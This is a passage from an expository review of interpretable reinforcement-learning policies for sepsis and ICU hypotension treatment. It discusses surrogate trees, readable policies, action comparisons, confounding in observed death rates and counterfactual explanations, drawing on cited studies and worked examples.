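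Earlier treatment, which is part of the AI Clinician's state, causes the most trouble of this kind. If the policy usually continues a drug once a doctor has started it, the tree's best first test may be whether the patient is on norepinephrine now. Such a tree could have very high fidelity, but the doctor would learn from it only that the program recommends norepinephrine for patients already taking it.

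Li and colleagues provide direct evidence that a tree's tests depend on the fitting method as well as the policy. They distilled one neural network for a commercial fighting game into two trees, one by plain imitation and one by their advantage criterion, and ranked the features each tree used for attacks. The imitation tree relied mainly on basic information such as the distance to the opponent, while the other relied on how far the fighter had got in a sequence of linked blows. Li and colleagues consider the second account more reasonable, and someone who knows the game may well agree. But both trees imitate the same network, and the more reasonable account may not describe that network more accurately.

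### Whether people can use the trees

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested whether people can predict a policy's behaviour from a tree. They recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants predicted the car's next few actions in four scenes, then received an explanation of its policy and predicted again. Each participant's explanation took one of four forms: a decision tree of depth 3, a plain text version, a simplified text with a better layout, or a short program.

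People who saw the tree got more predictions right. The estimated advantage was a little over one question in four, compared with either text. Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a hospital that chose an explanation format by asking its doctors which they preferred might pick one that leaves them worse at predicting what the program will do. People with little background in computer science did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program.

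The study is limited evidence about clinical surrogates, because its participants were not doctors and highway driving is more familiar than the 48 variables of a sepsis model. All four formats also described the car's policy exactly, so participants never had to deal with a tree that was sometimes wrong. A complete tree of depth 3 has only seven tests, whereas the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. The developers regard the most frequent tests as an audit trail, but no one could keep a tree that large in mind.

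According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any action chosen by a VIPER tree can be explained by listing the tests that led to it. But a deep tree is not simulatable, meaning that a person could not work through it unaided to find out what the policy will do. The VIPER tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, 385 of which are leaves, and some of the paths to those leaves must contain at least nine tests.

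A single path through the tree is easier to read than the whole tree. Several tests on the same variable can be merged into a range, so "pressure below 70", "pressure above 55" and "pressure below 65" become "pressure between 55 and 65". A developer can print the path for one patient, or compare it with the path to another treatment. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a tree with DAgger and extracts a description of the agent's behavior from it as material for a written explanation, so the reader doesn't have to read the tree. But these explanations each cover one decision for one patient, and the doctor who wanted to know why the program favors early vasopressors over the course of three days would have to infer the rest.

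## Policies built to be readable without a surrogate

A surrogate tree may give different recommendations from the policy it describes, and the doctor reading it can't tell where. Developers can avoid this by making the policy itself small enough to read, so that the recommendation comes from the same tree, table or formula that the doctor sees. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is a single prediction, whether a defendant will be arrested again, so her claim about accuracy still needs testing on policies that choose a series of treatments.

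### Trees that carry a patient's history

A decision tree that uses only today's measurements treats two patients with the same measurements alike, even if one has been getting worse for a year. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) built trees that carry a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next. The trees are trained to imitate clinicians, without a reward, so they predict what a doctor would probably do and cannot identify a better treatment.

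The main example uses records of 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's disease study, and the decision at each visit is whether to order an MRI. The second example concerns antibiotics for 4,222 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, with eight measurements at each of up to six time steps.

At every visit, the tree receives the new measurements and a history vector, which in the Alzheimer's model is a list of eight numbers. Each test multiplies all these inputs by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a probability for each action, a prediction of the patient's next measurements, and a new history vector. The most probable leaf supplies the action, and its history vector goes back into the same tree at the next visit. During training, the tree grows one leaf at a time and keeps a new split only if it improves predictions for patients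 set aside for checking. The finished Alzheimer's trees had an average depth of 3.3.

A test on a weighted sum of a dozen inputs is hard to read, so Pace and colleagues simplify the tree for display. They treat the history as fixed at each visit, so it only shifts the thresholds. They then keep only the measurement with the largest weight in each test and remove branches that patients seldom reach. The result is a small, ordinary decision tree for each visit. For example, a patient with mild impairment and a shrunken hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, gets another scan. At the following visit, the patient may get another even if the hippocampus now looks acceptable, provided the dementia rating has changed. A patient with established severe dementia gets no more scans, since they would add nothing to the diagnosis.

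This simplification brings back some of the fidelity problem. The full Alzheimer's model matched clinicians' choices 77.6% of the time and the simplified tree 74.7%. For antibiotics, the figures were 79.9% and 75.9%, so the full and simplified versions must disagree on at least 4% of decisions. Adjusting the thresholds with the predicted measurements recovered less than one percentage point for either model.

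As a black-box baseline, Pace and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which also carries information from one visit to the next. They compared the models by the probability that a model scores a visit with a scan above a visit without one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the Alzheimer's data, the full tree scored 0.62, the simplified tree and the network each scored 0.59, and a tree without history scored 0.53. On antibiotics, the tree scored 0.68 and the network 0.67. The readable trees with history therefore predicted about as well as the network, but none of these models predicts clinicians well. The method scored 0.99 on 1,000 simulated patients whose doctor treated anyone with a positive test in the last three time steps. It can therefore recover a rule that depends on the past when the doctor follows it consistently.

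Five practising British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions. The tree without history scored 9.3 out of ten, POETREE 8.3 and the neural network 0.3. The network probably scored so low because the clinicians saw its memory as rows of eight unlabelled numbers. POETREE's history vector consists of similar numbers, which the clinicians raised as a limitation in their feedback. A doctor can see that a threshold has changed since the last visit, but not which part of the patient's history changed it.

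An imitation tree can also be used to recommend treatments. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a readable tree to clinicians' choices and builds a policy from the most frequent actions in each patient state. Developers can vary how many of these actions the policy may use. This controls how far the policy departs from current practice, and therefore how many past patients can contribute to off-policy evaluation. The paper reports that such policies can outperform current practice in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Any gain would come from treating similar patients more consistently, since the method never recommends actions that doctors rarely choose.

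### Solving only the decisions on which doctors differ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, start from the limits of hospital records. If doctors treat all similar patients the same way, the records contain no evidence about the alternatives, so a policy might as well leave those decisions alone. The team's fuller version, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, appeared in 2022 and works as follows:

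1. A model learns to predict the doctors' treatment from the patient's variables. The weights it learns then determine how similar two patients are.
2. An hour in a patient's stay becomes a decision point if at least 20 very similar patients received one treatment and at least 20 received another.
3. An algorithm groups the decision points into regions. It splits a region further if the patients given different treatments differ too much on average, or if too many patients leave the region and return within three steps.
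4. The team shortens each patient's record to the regions visited, with one treatment per visit, ending in survival or death.
5. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting, as for the AI Clinician, and calculate the best treatment for each region.

The data came from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, and the policy covers only hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The procedure reduced 102,844 such hours to 19 decision regions, compared with the AI Clinician's 750 states. The treatment choices are fluids, vasopressors, both, or neither. The problem is small enough that applying the Bellman equation repeatedly finds the exact optimum for the model, so no neural network is needed to approximate the Q-values.

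The team solved the problem under three reward functions. One rewards survival at 30 days, another penalizes the observed death rate for each combination of region and treatment, and the last penalizes low blood pressure. All three policies fit into one chart beside current practice, so a clinician can compare them region by region and see where the choice of reward matters. In region 2, for instance, blood pressure is only slightly low and most other measurements look normal. Doctors tend to give these patients vasopressors, and the blood-pressure policy recommends the same, but the two policies based on survival and death rates recommend no treatment.

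Other charts show the average measurements in each region, how they changed after each treatment, and which regions patients moved to next. The doctor treating the man with pneumonia could look up the patient's region and see what happened to similar patients after fluid and after norepinephrine.

Off-policy evaluation estimated the value of current practice at −0.67 and the values of the three policies at between −0.48 and −0.30, where higher is better. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients who contribute to an estimate, was 705 to 785 for the new policies and 1,000 for current practice. Earlier hypotension policies learned from the same database had effective sample sizes of a few hundred at most. The larger sample size is an advantage of staying close to what doctors do. But the comparison includes no black-box policy, so it doesn't measure how much performance was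 lost in the reduction to 19 regions.

Clinicians reviewed drafts during the work and asked for extra variables and a focus on pressures below 65. The survival policy's estimated gain over current practice then rose from 0.15 to 0.37. The team attributes the increase to the feedback, which is plausible, but restricting the analysis to sicker patients also changed the problem the policy was solving.

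### Short formulas for doses

Unlike the hypotension policies, the policy Pettit and colleagues produced specifies doses, though for hypothetical drugs in their sepsis simulation. Each of the 11 drugs strengthens or blocks the effect of one cytokine, and its dose, between −1 and 1, can change every 12 hours.

The researchers first trained a neural network to set all 11 doses. They then tried fixing each dose at −1 or 1, and kept it fixed if performance fell by less than 5%. For the remaining drugs, a search program looked for short formulas to replace the network. Finally, they set doses to zero wherever this barely reduced performance. The finished policy leaves six drugs unused, gives three at constant doses, and sets two by formula.

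In tests on 100 simulated patient types, 55.7% of patients died without treatment. The neural network reduced mortality to 10.3%, and the finished formulas reduced it to 29.0%. Nearly all of the increase over the neural network came when the team fixed some doses as constants, which raised mortality from 10.3% to 37.0%. Later steps reversed part of that increase. The formulas themselves may therefore add little to mortality, while no longer adjusting several drugs to the patient added a lot.

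One of the formulas sets the dose of the drug acting on IL-8, a cytokine with which damaged cells summon help:

dose = cos(IL8 − IL1)

IL-1 is a cytokine that spreads inflammation. Pettit and colleagues explain that a growing gap between the two indicates dangerous inflammation, and that the policy responds by reducing IL-8. In the range they discuss, the gap runs from 0 to about 0.5, so the dose falls only from 1 to about 0.88. The drug still strengthens IL-8 almost as much as it can, and a constant dose would describe the policy fairly well. The formula is short enough that a reader can check the biological explanation against it with a pocket calculator.

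### Delphi's rules and its neural network

In *Delphi* (2026), Tao, Qin and colleagues introduced a sepsis treatment system that they present as safe and interpretable. They trained it on 16,753 patient records from MIMIC-III and tested it on 4,189. The system sorts measurements into categories such as low and high, and links them in a graph of presumed causes and effects. A neural network summarizes the graph as the patient's state, and a second network estimates Q-values. A set of if-then rules scores the treatments separately, and the system combines these scores with the Q-values.

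One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a mean pressure of 55 mmHg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, the program counts the conditions as 0.9 and 0.7 fulfilled. It multiplies these two values by a learned confidence in the rule, here 0.8, to give the recommendation a score of about 0.50.

Tao and colleagues call the rules guardrails, but a score of 0.50 is only one weight in the decision, and a high enough Q-value could presumably outweigh it. Training can also reduce the confidence in any rule. Some rules come from clinical guidelines, and the team extracted the others from a previously trained Q-network. Those extracted rules largely repeat a network's preferences, so they can't serve as an independent check on them.

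The claim of interpretability is also only partly justified. A doctor can read the rules but not the networks. A language model writes an explanation from the patient's data, the Q-values and the active rules. Doctors' ratings of that explanation don't show that it describes what determined the treatment.

Tao and colleagues also cite off-policy estimates, including a test in which they removed the rules:

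| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Average over 100 resamples | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | 1.47 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Delphi without rules | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| AI Clinician with 100 states | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 |

The doubly robust method combines importance sampling with a model's value estimates. Delphi leads clearly in two of the three columns and comes last in the third. Averaging over random resamples of the patients nearly halves its first score, which suggests that a few heavily weighted patients produced the lead. None of the columns measures safety directly.

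Eight intensive-care physicians rated treatment decisions for 50 patients on a seven-point scale, without being told whether Delphi or the patient's own doctor had made them. Delphi's decisions averaged 5.01 for safety and 5.40 for understandability, against 4.54 and 4.96 for the doctors' decisions. The physicians spent 12.1 seconds on each Delphi recommendation and 4.2 on each doctor's decision. Tao and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of reflection, but longer text would also take more time to read, and 12 seconds is not long enough to trace a recommendation through the system. When physicians rejected Delphi's advice, their most common reason was that it left out key factors (30%), followed by its being too simple for their clinical judgement (25%).

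### What small policies leave out

The doctor treating the man with pneumonia can't use the hypotension framework to decide when to start norepinephrine, because it records only one treatment per visit to a region. A patient who had three hours of fluid and then norepinephrine counts as having received both, the same as a patient who got them together. The framework's four treatment choices also leave out the doses, as merged actions do in a surrogate tree. The team argues that the dose is easier to settle once a doctor has chosen the type of treatment, but in sepsis doctors also disagree about the balance between fluid and norepinephrine.

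Coarser states don't necessarily lower a policy's estimated value. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with 750 states, four versions of importance sampling gave it values from −0.84 to 0.94. With 100 states, the values ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. Larger groups contain more patients who received each treatment, which probably makes the estimates steadier, but that doesn't mean patients would do better. Pettit and colleagues could count deaths directly in their simulator, where the neural network did clearly better than the readable policy.

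A readable policy can also rest on biased data. In the hypotension framework, regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the most severe hypotension, and two of the three policies recommend no treatment for them. Clinicians noticed this because the chart has only 19 regions. The team suggests that such patients tended to do badly whatever treatment they received, so the algorithm learned that treatment has little benefit. Alternatively, doctors may have given more treatment to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show. To find out why doctors had departed from the policies' advice, the team read the progress notes of 50 patients. The notes contained plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments.

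## Comparing the recommended treatment with its alternatives

A doctor who could read the whole policy might still want a narrower explanation. The doctor treating the man with pneumonia, for example, has to choose now between fluid and norepinephrine. An action comparison shows her how much higher the program rates the recommended treatment than the alternatives in the same state. Providing one takes developers little work, because most policies already score every treatment to choose a recommendation. But the scores are easy to misread, and some are based on very little evidence.

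### Ranked values and stated gaps

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes a chart of this kind. The team retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database originally used to train it, and drew a bar for each of five treatments, ranked by Q-value. The colour of each bar showed how often doctors in the records had chosen that treatment for similar patients. The model has 25 treatments, so the chart might omit the one a doctor had in mind.

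She could also mistake the score for a chance of survival. If we ignore the discount factor, a survival probability p corresponds to a Q-value of 200p − 100 on the AI Clinician's scale. The Q-values in the earlier example, 44.6 for norepinephrine and 34.7 for fluid, therefore correspond to survival probabilities of about 72% and 67%. The bar for norepinephrine would be more than a quarter longer than the bar for fluid, although the probabilities differ by only about five percentage points. Developers could avoid this by converting the Q-values to survival probabilities before they draw the chart.

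The team noticed that the model often gives several treatments similar values. This is partly because a Q-value assumes that the treatment is given for one four-hour step, after which the same policy makes all the remaining choices and can often make up for a poor first one. A gap of 2 points, or one percentage point of survival, therefore looks negligible, but a doctor who faced that gap at each of 18 steps and took the worse treatment every time would lose about 33 points, or 17 percentage points of survival. Two bars of nearly equal length may mean that the choice hardly matters even if repeated, or only that it hardly matters at a single step.

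A program can also state the gap in a sentence, such as "norepinephrine scores 9.9 points higher than more fluid". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Khan and colleagues with an early version of this in 2009, and Juozapaitis and colleagues with a 2019 refinement called reward decomposition. When designers reward several things, the model can keep a separate Q-value for each, so the gap can be split into parts. Norepinephrine might lead by 12 points on survival and trail by 2.1 on side effects. The doctor can then see which trade-off the program is making, and she may disagree with it. The AI Clinician's gaps can't be split this way because it has only one reward, for survival or death.

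### What the score assumes about later treatment

A Q-value assumes that the policy chooses every later treatment. The doctor will more naturally read the chart as a forecast of what happens if she gives a treatment and then carries on as she normally would. The two readings can rank the treatments differently. Suppose that a model estimates the following survival probabilities for another patient:

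| First treatment | If the policy is followed afterwards | If doctors continue as usual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More fluid | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Vasopressor | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The program displays the first column and recommends fluid. If the doctor accepts the recommendation and then treats the patient in her usual way, his chance of survival is 0.58. If she starts the vasopressor instead, it is 0.62.

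The Bellman equation shows where the reversal comes from. In either column, the first treatment leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, and only the value of those states differs:

Q_policy(s, a) − Q_usual(s, a) = γ · Σ T(s′, s, a) · ( V_policy(s′) − V_usual(s′) )

The left side measures how much a first treatment depends on the correct follow-up. It is 0.12 for fluid and 0.04 for the vasopressor. Fluid might work well here only if someone starts norepinephrine promptly once the fluid stops helping. The policy does this, but doctors tend to delay it. The ranking reverses because the difference in dependence, 0.08, is larger than the displayed gap of 0.04. The AI Clinician produces many small gaps, which are the easiest to reverse.

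A real team would probably do something in between. Suppose it follows the program for the rest of the stay with probability p, and otherwise carries on as usual. Fluid is then worth 0.58 + 0.12p and the vasopressor 0.62 + 0.04p, so fluid is the better first treatment only if p is above 0.5. Several doctors usually look after an intensive-care patient over three days, and the one who reads the chart can't guarantee what the others will do.

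The problem is smaller when the policy is closer to usual care. The two columns would probably be similar for a network like the one Lan and colleagues trained to agree with clinicians nine times out of ten. The AI Clinician departs much further from usual care, so its assumption is strong.

Developers can calculate the second column by using the doctors' treatment probabilities in the Bellman equation in place of the policy. The records suit this calculation better because usual care followed each treatment in them. Another remedy is to name the later treatment on the screen, for example "fluid now, provided that norepinephrine follows at the next step if the pressure is still low."

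People seem to explain decisions this way of their own accord. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which 30 people watched a program play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of its behaviour. Most explanations referred to a later action that the current one made possible, such as an attack that required training soldiers first. The researchers then built a system that predicts the later action and includes it in its explanations. In a test with 90 people, these explanations gave better results than two earlier kinds. Neither experiment involved judging medical treatments.

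### Death rates among similar patients

A display of observed death rates can compare treatments without assuming that anyone follows a policy. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one for sepsis. A neural network finds the 100 cases in MIMIC-IV most similar to the patient's current condition. When the doctor selects a plan for fluid and vasopressors, the program shows what share of the similar patients who received that plan died in hospital, how common the plan was, and any statistically significant difference from the other plans. If fewer than 10 of the 100 received the plan, the program makes no recommendation about it.

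The doctor will take a lower rate to mean that the treatment saves lives. The rate only describes the patients who got the treatment, and doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Suppose that 40 of the 100 similar patients are sicker than the rest in a way that the records don't show, for instance because their skin is mottled, a sign of poor circulation. Suppose also that norepinephrine lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in everyone:

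| | Less ill | Sicker | Deaths | Displayed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid | 50 patients, 20% die | 10 patients, 60% die | 16 of 60 | 27% |
| Norepinephrine | 10 patients, 10% die | 30 patients, 50% die | 16 of 40 | 40% |

Norepinephrine is better for every patient in the table, but the screen would show it as 13 points worse. Finding more closely matched patients doesn't help if nobody recorded the condition of their skin. Q-values have the same weakness, because the transition probabilities used to compute them are also estimated from patients whom doctors had selected for treatment.

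The rates are also imprecise. If two of ten patients died, the display shows 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A second version of the display predicts whether the patient will be on a vasopressor in 12 hours, as a sign of how ill he will be. But a patient who starts norepinephrine now may well still be on it then, so the treatment would appear to cause deterioration even if it worked.

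In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) rank twelve plans by the death rate among similar patients and recommend the plan with the lowest rate. Before testing the system's advice on 228 physicians, they evaluated it by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients set aside from training. Overall, its estimated value was 2.97 points above that of the doctors' own decisions. It was 1.43 points below among patients for whom the plausible plans differed widely, and 2.98 points below among patients with abnormal results in at least five groups of measurements. Neither shortfall is distinguishable from zero, but in both groups the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. Severity alone made no such difference. The comparison was therefore less reliable when several treatments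 looked reasonable, which is when a doctor would most want its help.

### Preferences recovered from behaviour

A single score or death rate hides what a doctor gives up by choosing one treatment over another. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe treatment decisions as trade-offs between predicted outcomes. Their method starts from what doctors did and works back to the preferences that would account for it, which is called inverse reinforcement learning:

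1. A model learns from the records to predict a patient's next measurements under each possible treatment, given the patient's whole history.
2. The reward for a treatment is a weighted sum of those predictions. The weights are unknown, so the algorithm begins with random ones.
3. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights and estimates the outcomes it would lead to over time.
4. It compares these with the outcomes under the doctors' decisions, adjusts the weights to bring the two closer, and returns to the third step.

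The final weights are the explanation. In an example with invented predictions, chemotherapy would leave a patient with a tumour score of 0.4 and a side-effect score of 0.6, and waiting would leave him with 0.6 and 0.3. A doctor with weights of −0.7 for the tumour and −0.3 for side effects gets a reward of −0.46 from treating and −0.51 from waiting, so considering this step alone, she treats. A second doctor accepts the same predictions and differs only in caring more about side effects, so her weights are swapped. She gets −0.54 from treating and −0.39 from waiting, so she waits.

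Bica and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated patients, where they knew the true weights. The method recovered these weights better than the alternatives did, and a version that ignored the patients' history failed. They then applied it to 6,631 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, as medical guidelines would suggest. The resulting policy matched the doctors' decisions 83.4% of the time, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the other methods.

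Bica and colleagues claim only that doctors prescribe antibiotics as if their main aim were to bring down a fever. Doctors who want to clear an infection would look the same in the data, because the records contain the temperature but not the infection itself. The method also explains doctors' preferences rather than a program's. Developers could in principle apply it to a learned policy, but they would have to estimate the outcomes, since no patients have been treated under that policy.

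The predictions in the first step are subject to a form of confounding that builds up over time, because each treatment changes the measurements that influence the next one. An ordinary prediction model mixes up these effects. Bica and colleagues use a model designed to correct for them, but the correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. It would also fail if one of those influences, such as mottled skin, went unrecorded.

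### Few cases behind a large gap

A treatment can also get the highest estimated value by chance. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarizes an objection that Jeter and colleagues raised against the AI Clinician in 2019. In very ill patients, common treatments have consistently low estimated rewards because many of these patients die whatever treatment they receive. Rare treatments have noisy estimates, some of them high. An algorithm that chooses the treatment with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick a rare one, which may be dangerous for severely ill patients.

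Chance alone can make a rarely used treatment look better than the usual one. If 70% of patients in a given state survive regardless of treatment, and doctors gave one treatment 400 times, its estimated survival rate will be close to 70%. If they gave each of ten others only six times, the probability that all six patients on a particular one survived is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and the probability that this happened for at least one of the ten is about 71%. If it did happen, the chart would show that treatment at 100% survival and the usual one at about 70%.

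Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's group had trained its own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, so its results showed little about the AI Clinician. They also dismissed a worrying example of one patient's treatment as cherry-picked, and said that their model does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. The first point is fair, but the last depends on what counts as "almost never". An average state contains about 260 four-hour steps, so the 5% mark that Komorowski's team used to defend its recommendations is only 13 cases, and many recommendations fall below that mark.

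The chart in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* uses colour to mark rare treatments, so doctors can be wary of a long bar for one of them. It also omits values for treatments that doctors had chosen five times or fewer in a state, but a treatment chosen six times would still be shown. A count beside each bar, or an interval around its end, would give the doctor more information than a colour.

### Whether the records can tell treatments apart

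Even with plenty of cases, a comparison is useful only if the treatments made a measurable difference. Park and colleagues tested this using hourly data on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and a second American database. They trained 81 neural networks to predict how three standard measures of severity would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks received the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor over the coming hours. Others had every dose replaced by the average to remove the information about treatment. A third group received the doses without the patient's condition.

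Networks trained with the doses predicted barely better than networks trained without them. The team also tested the dose-trained networks with false doses, either all zeros or real doses shuffled among patients. This changed the typical error by less than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity measures and by less than 0.1 for the third.

Doctors gave similar patients different doses, but these differences were only weakly related to how ill the patients were some hours later. If doctors treated similar patients identically, the patient's condition would be enough to predict the dose, which could explain the weak relationship. But when Park and colleagues predicted the doses from the patient's condition, the predictions were poor, particularly for fluid.

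This doesn't show that fluid and norepinephrine have no effect. Park and colleagues point out that their networks may have failed to use the doses well, that filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike, and that doctors probably stayed within a safe range where moderate differences in dose matter little. An average over all hours could also hide a large effect in a few critical ones. But a policy's Q-values come from the same kind of records. If the doses in those records hardly help to predict the next 18 hours, a large difference between two treatments' Q-values is more likely to reflect noise or confounding than a real difference in their effects.

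### Finding the records an estimate depends on

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, give clinicians a way to inspect the evidence. A transition is one time step from one patient's record: the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. Its influence is the relative change in a policy's estimated value when one deletes it:

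influence of transition j = |v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|

Here v is the estimate from all the data and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j. Refitting the model after every deletion would take far too long, so the paper derives formulas that give the exact answer directly. A transition tends to have high influence if the policy would have chosen the same treatment, if few similar transitions exist, and if it leads to unusual rewards.

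If no transition changes the estimate by more than a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the estimate passes this check. Otherwise, a clinician reviews the influential transitions and decides whether they are typical. No review is needed when an influential transition ends in a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, because the data then can't evaluate the policy.

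Gottesman and colleagues tried this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar cases, and the evaluation used 6,863 transitions. Six exceeded the threshold, and one of them changed the estimate by 29%. It showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive-care specialist saw that the patient had been awake, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a harmless dip. In a second case, the treatment appeared one step too late, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected these records, neither transition was still influential.

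The formulas also cover the Q-value of one treatment in one state, so developers could test a displayed gap between two treatments by removing the most influential transition and checking whether norepinephrine still had a higher Q-value than fluid. A doctor might learn more from being told "this preference depends on two patients" than from the size of the gap. But the check does not detect confounding. If doctors gave norepinephrine to sicker patients in a thousand records, each record would have little influence, and the wrong estimate would still pass the check.

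### Whether a comparison is easier to follow

Comparison can also shorten the explanation of a whole policy. A program might tell the doctor that its policy matches her usual practice, except that it starts norepinephrine earlier when lactate is high. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find such contrastive explanations easier to use than complete ones.

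The task was a maze on a 20-by-20 grid. Participants memorized a simple rule followed by a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree to predict a different player's next move. Every leaf gave a move in the complete version of the tree, while some leaves in the contrastive version showed only that the player does the same as Alice. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. The team recruited 87 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice.

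| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster | Rated easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No clear difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No clear difference |

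The contrastive trees did not do significantly better than the complete trees on any measure, even when they were half the size. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, so the case for complete trees rests on speed and perceived difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, although 98% of participants could still apply it when tested halfway through. They also think contrastive explanations might do better if the complete tree had many more than ten leaves, as it would for most treatment policies.

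The study used non-clinical participants and a non-clinical task, and it compared descriptions of a whole policy, so it provides little evidence about a chart of two treatments for one patient. A doctor also knows her own practice far better than the participants knew Alice's rule, but her practice can't be summarized in one sentence, and the colleague who takes over in the evening may practice differently.

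## Counterfactual patients and counterfactual courses of treatment

An action comparison keeps the patient's state fixed and varies the treatment. The doctor might also ask how different the man with pneumonia would have to be for the program to recommend more fluid or, if he dies, whether he would have lived under other treatment. Researchers call the answers to both questions counterfactual explanations, although the first describes the program and the second describes the patient. A state counterfactual is a changed patient state in which the policy would have recommended something else, and anyone who can run the policy can check it. A history counterfactual is an estimate of how a particular past patient would have fared under other treatment, which nobody can check because the patient never received that treatment.

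### The smallest change that alters the recommendation

To find a state counterfactual for a state s and an alternative treatment a′, a search program looks for the state s′ that solves

minimize d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

This is the method from the refused-loan example, with the policy in place of the bank's model. The distance d usually divides the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread. Suppose the spread is 12 mmHg for blood pressure and 2 mmol/L for lactate. Raising the man's pressure from 62 to 67 is a distance of 0.42, and lowering his lactate from 3.8 to 2.4 is a distance of 0.70. If either change alone would switch the recommendation to fluid without norepinephrine, the search returns the smaller change, and the screen shows the doctor that the program would have recommended fluid alone at a pressure of 67. She learns that the decision was close, and she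 might measure the pressure again before acting.

The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the nearest of its 750 groups, so a state counterfactual changes the patient's variables just enough to move them into a neighbouring group with a different recommendation. With 48 variables, the smallest such change usually alters most of them slightly, and a list of forty tiny changes is of little use to a doctor. Developers can add a penalty for each variable that changes, which shortens the list but makes the remaining changes larger.

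### Nearby states that a patient can't reach

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) found only two methods that generated state counterfactuals for reinforcement learning, both of which altered the screen images of video games. They object that such methods treat each decision in isolation. Two states with similar measurements can be far apart in time or have no path between them.

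Some nearby states are physiologically impossible. Gajcin and Dusparic borrow an example in which a program advises someone to get a master's degree without getting any older. The intensive-care equivalent is changing the man's pressure to 67 and leaving everything else the same. Whatever raised his pressure would probably have changed his heart rate, urine output and lactate too, and the policy might respond differently to those combined changes.

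Some counterfactual states could occur in another patient but not in the one being treated. For example, the AI Clinician's state includes age, and no treatment can make a 64-year-old patient 50. Developers can forbid changes to age, but they can't easily list every combination of measurements that no treatment could produce.

A third kind of state could have been reached only earlier. The program might have recommended more fluid if the man had received half a litre instead of two. This helps explain the policy, but the doctor can't take back fluid she has already given. If she had given less, his pressure and urine output would also have developed differently over the past six hours, so the search can't change the fluid total alone.

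Checking a proposed state against hospital records helps only with the first problem. A close match shows that some patient was once in such a state, perhaps on the third day of recovery, but not that this man could reach it by tonight.

Gajcin and Dusparic also propose counterfactuals that change the policy's objective and leave the patient unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained hypotension policies under three rewards, and their chart already allows this kind of comparison by showing where rewarding survival instead of blood pressure changes the recommendation. A doctor may find this more useful than an altered patient, because it shows her a choice the designers made that she can disagree with.

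### Measuring distance in treatments

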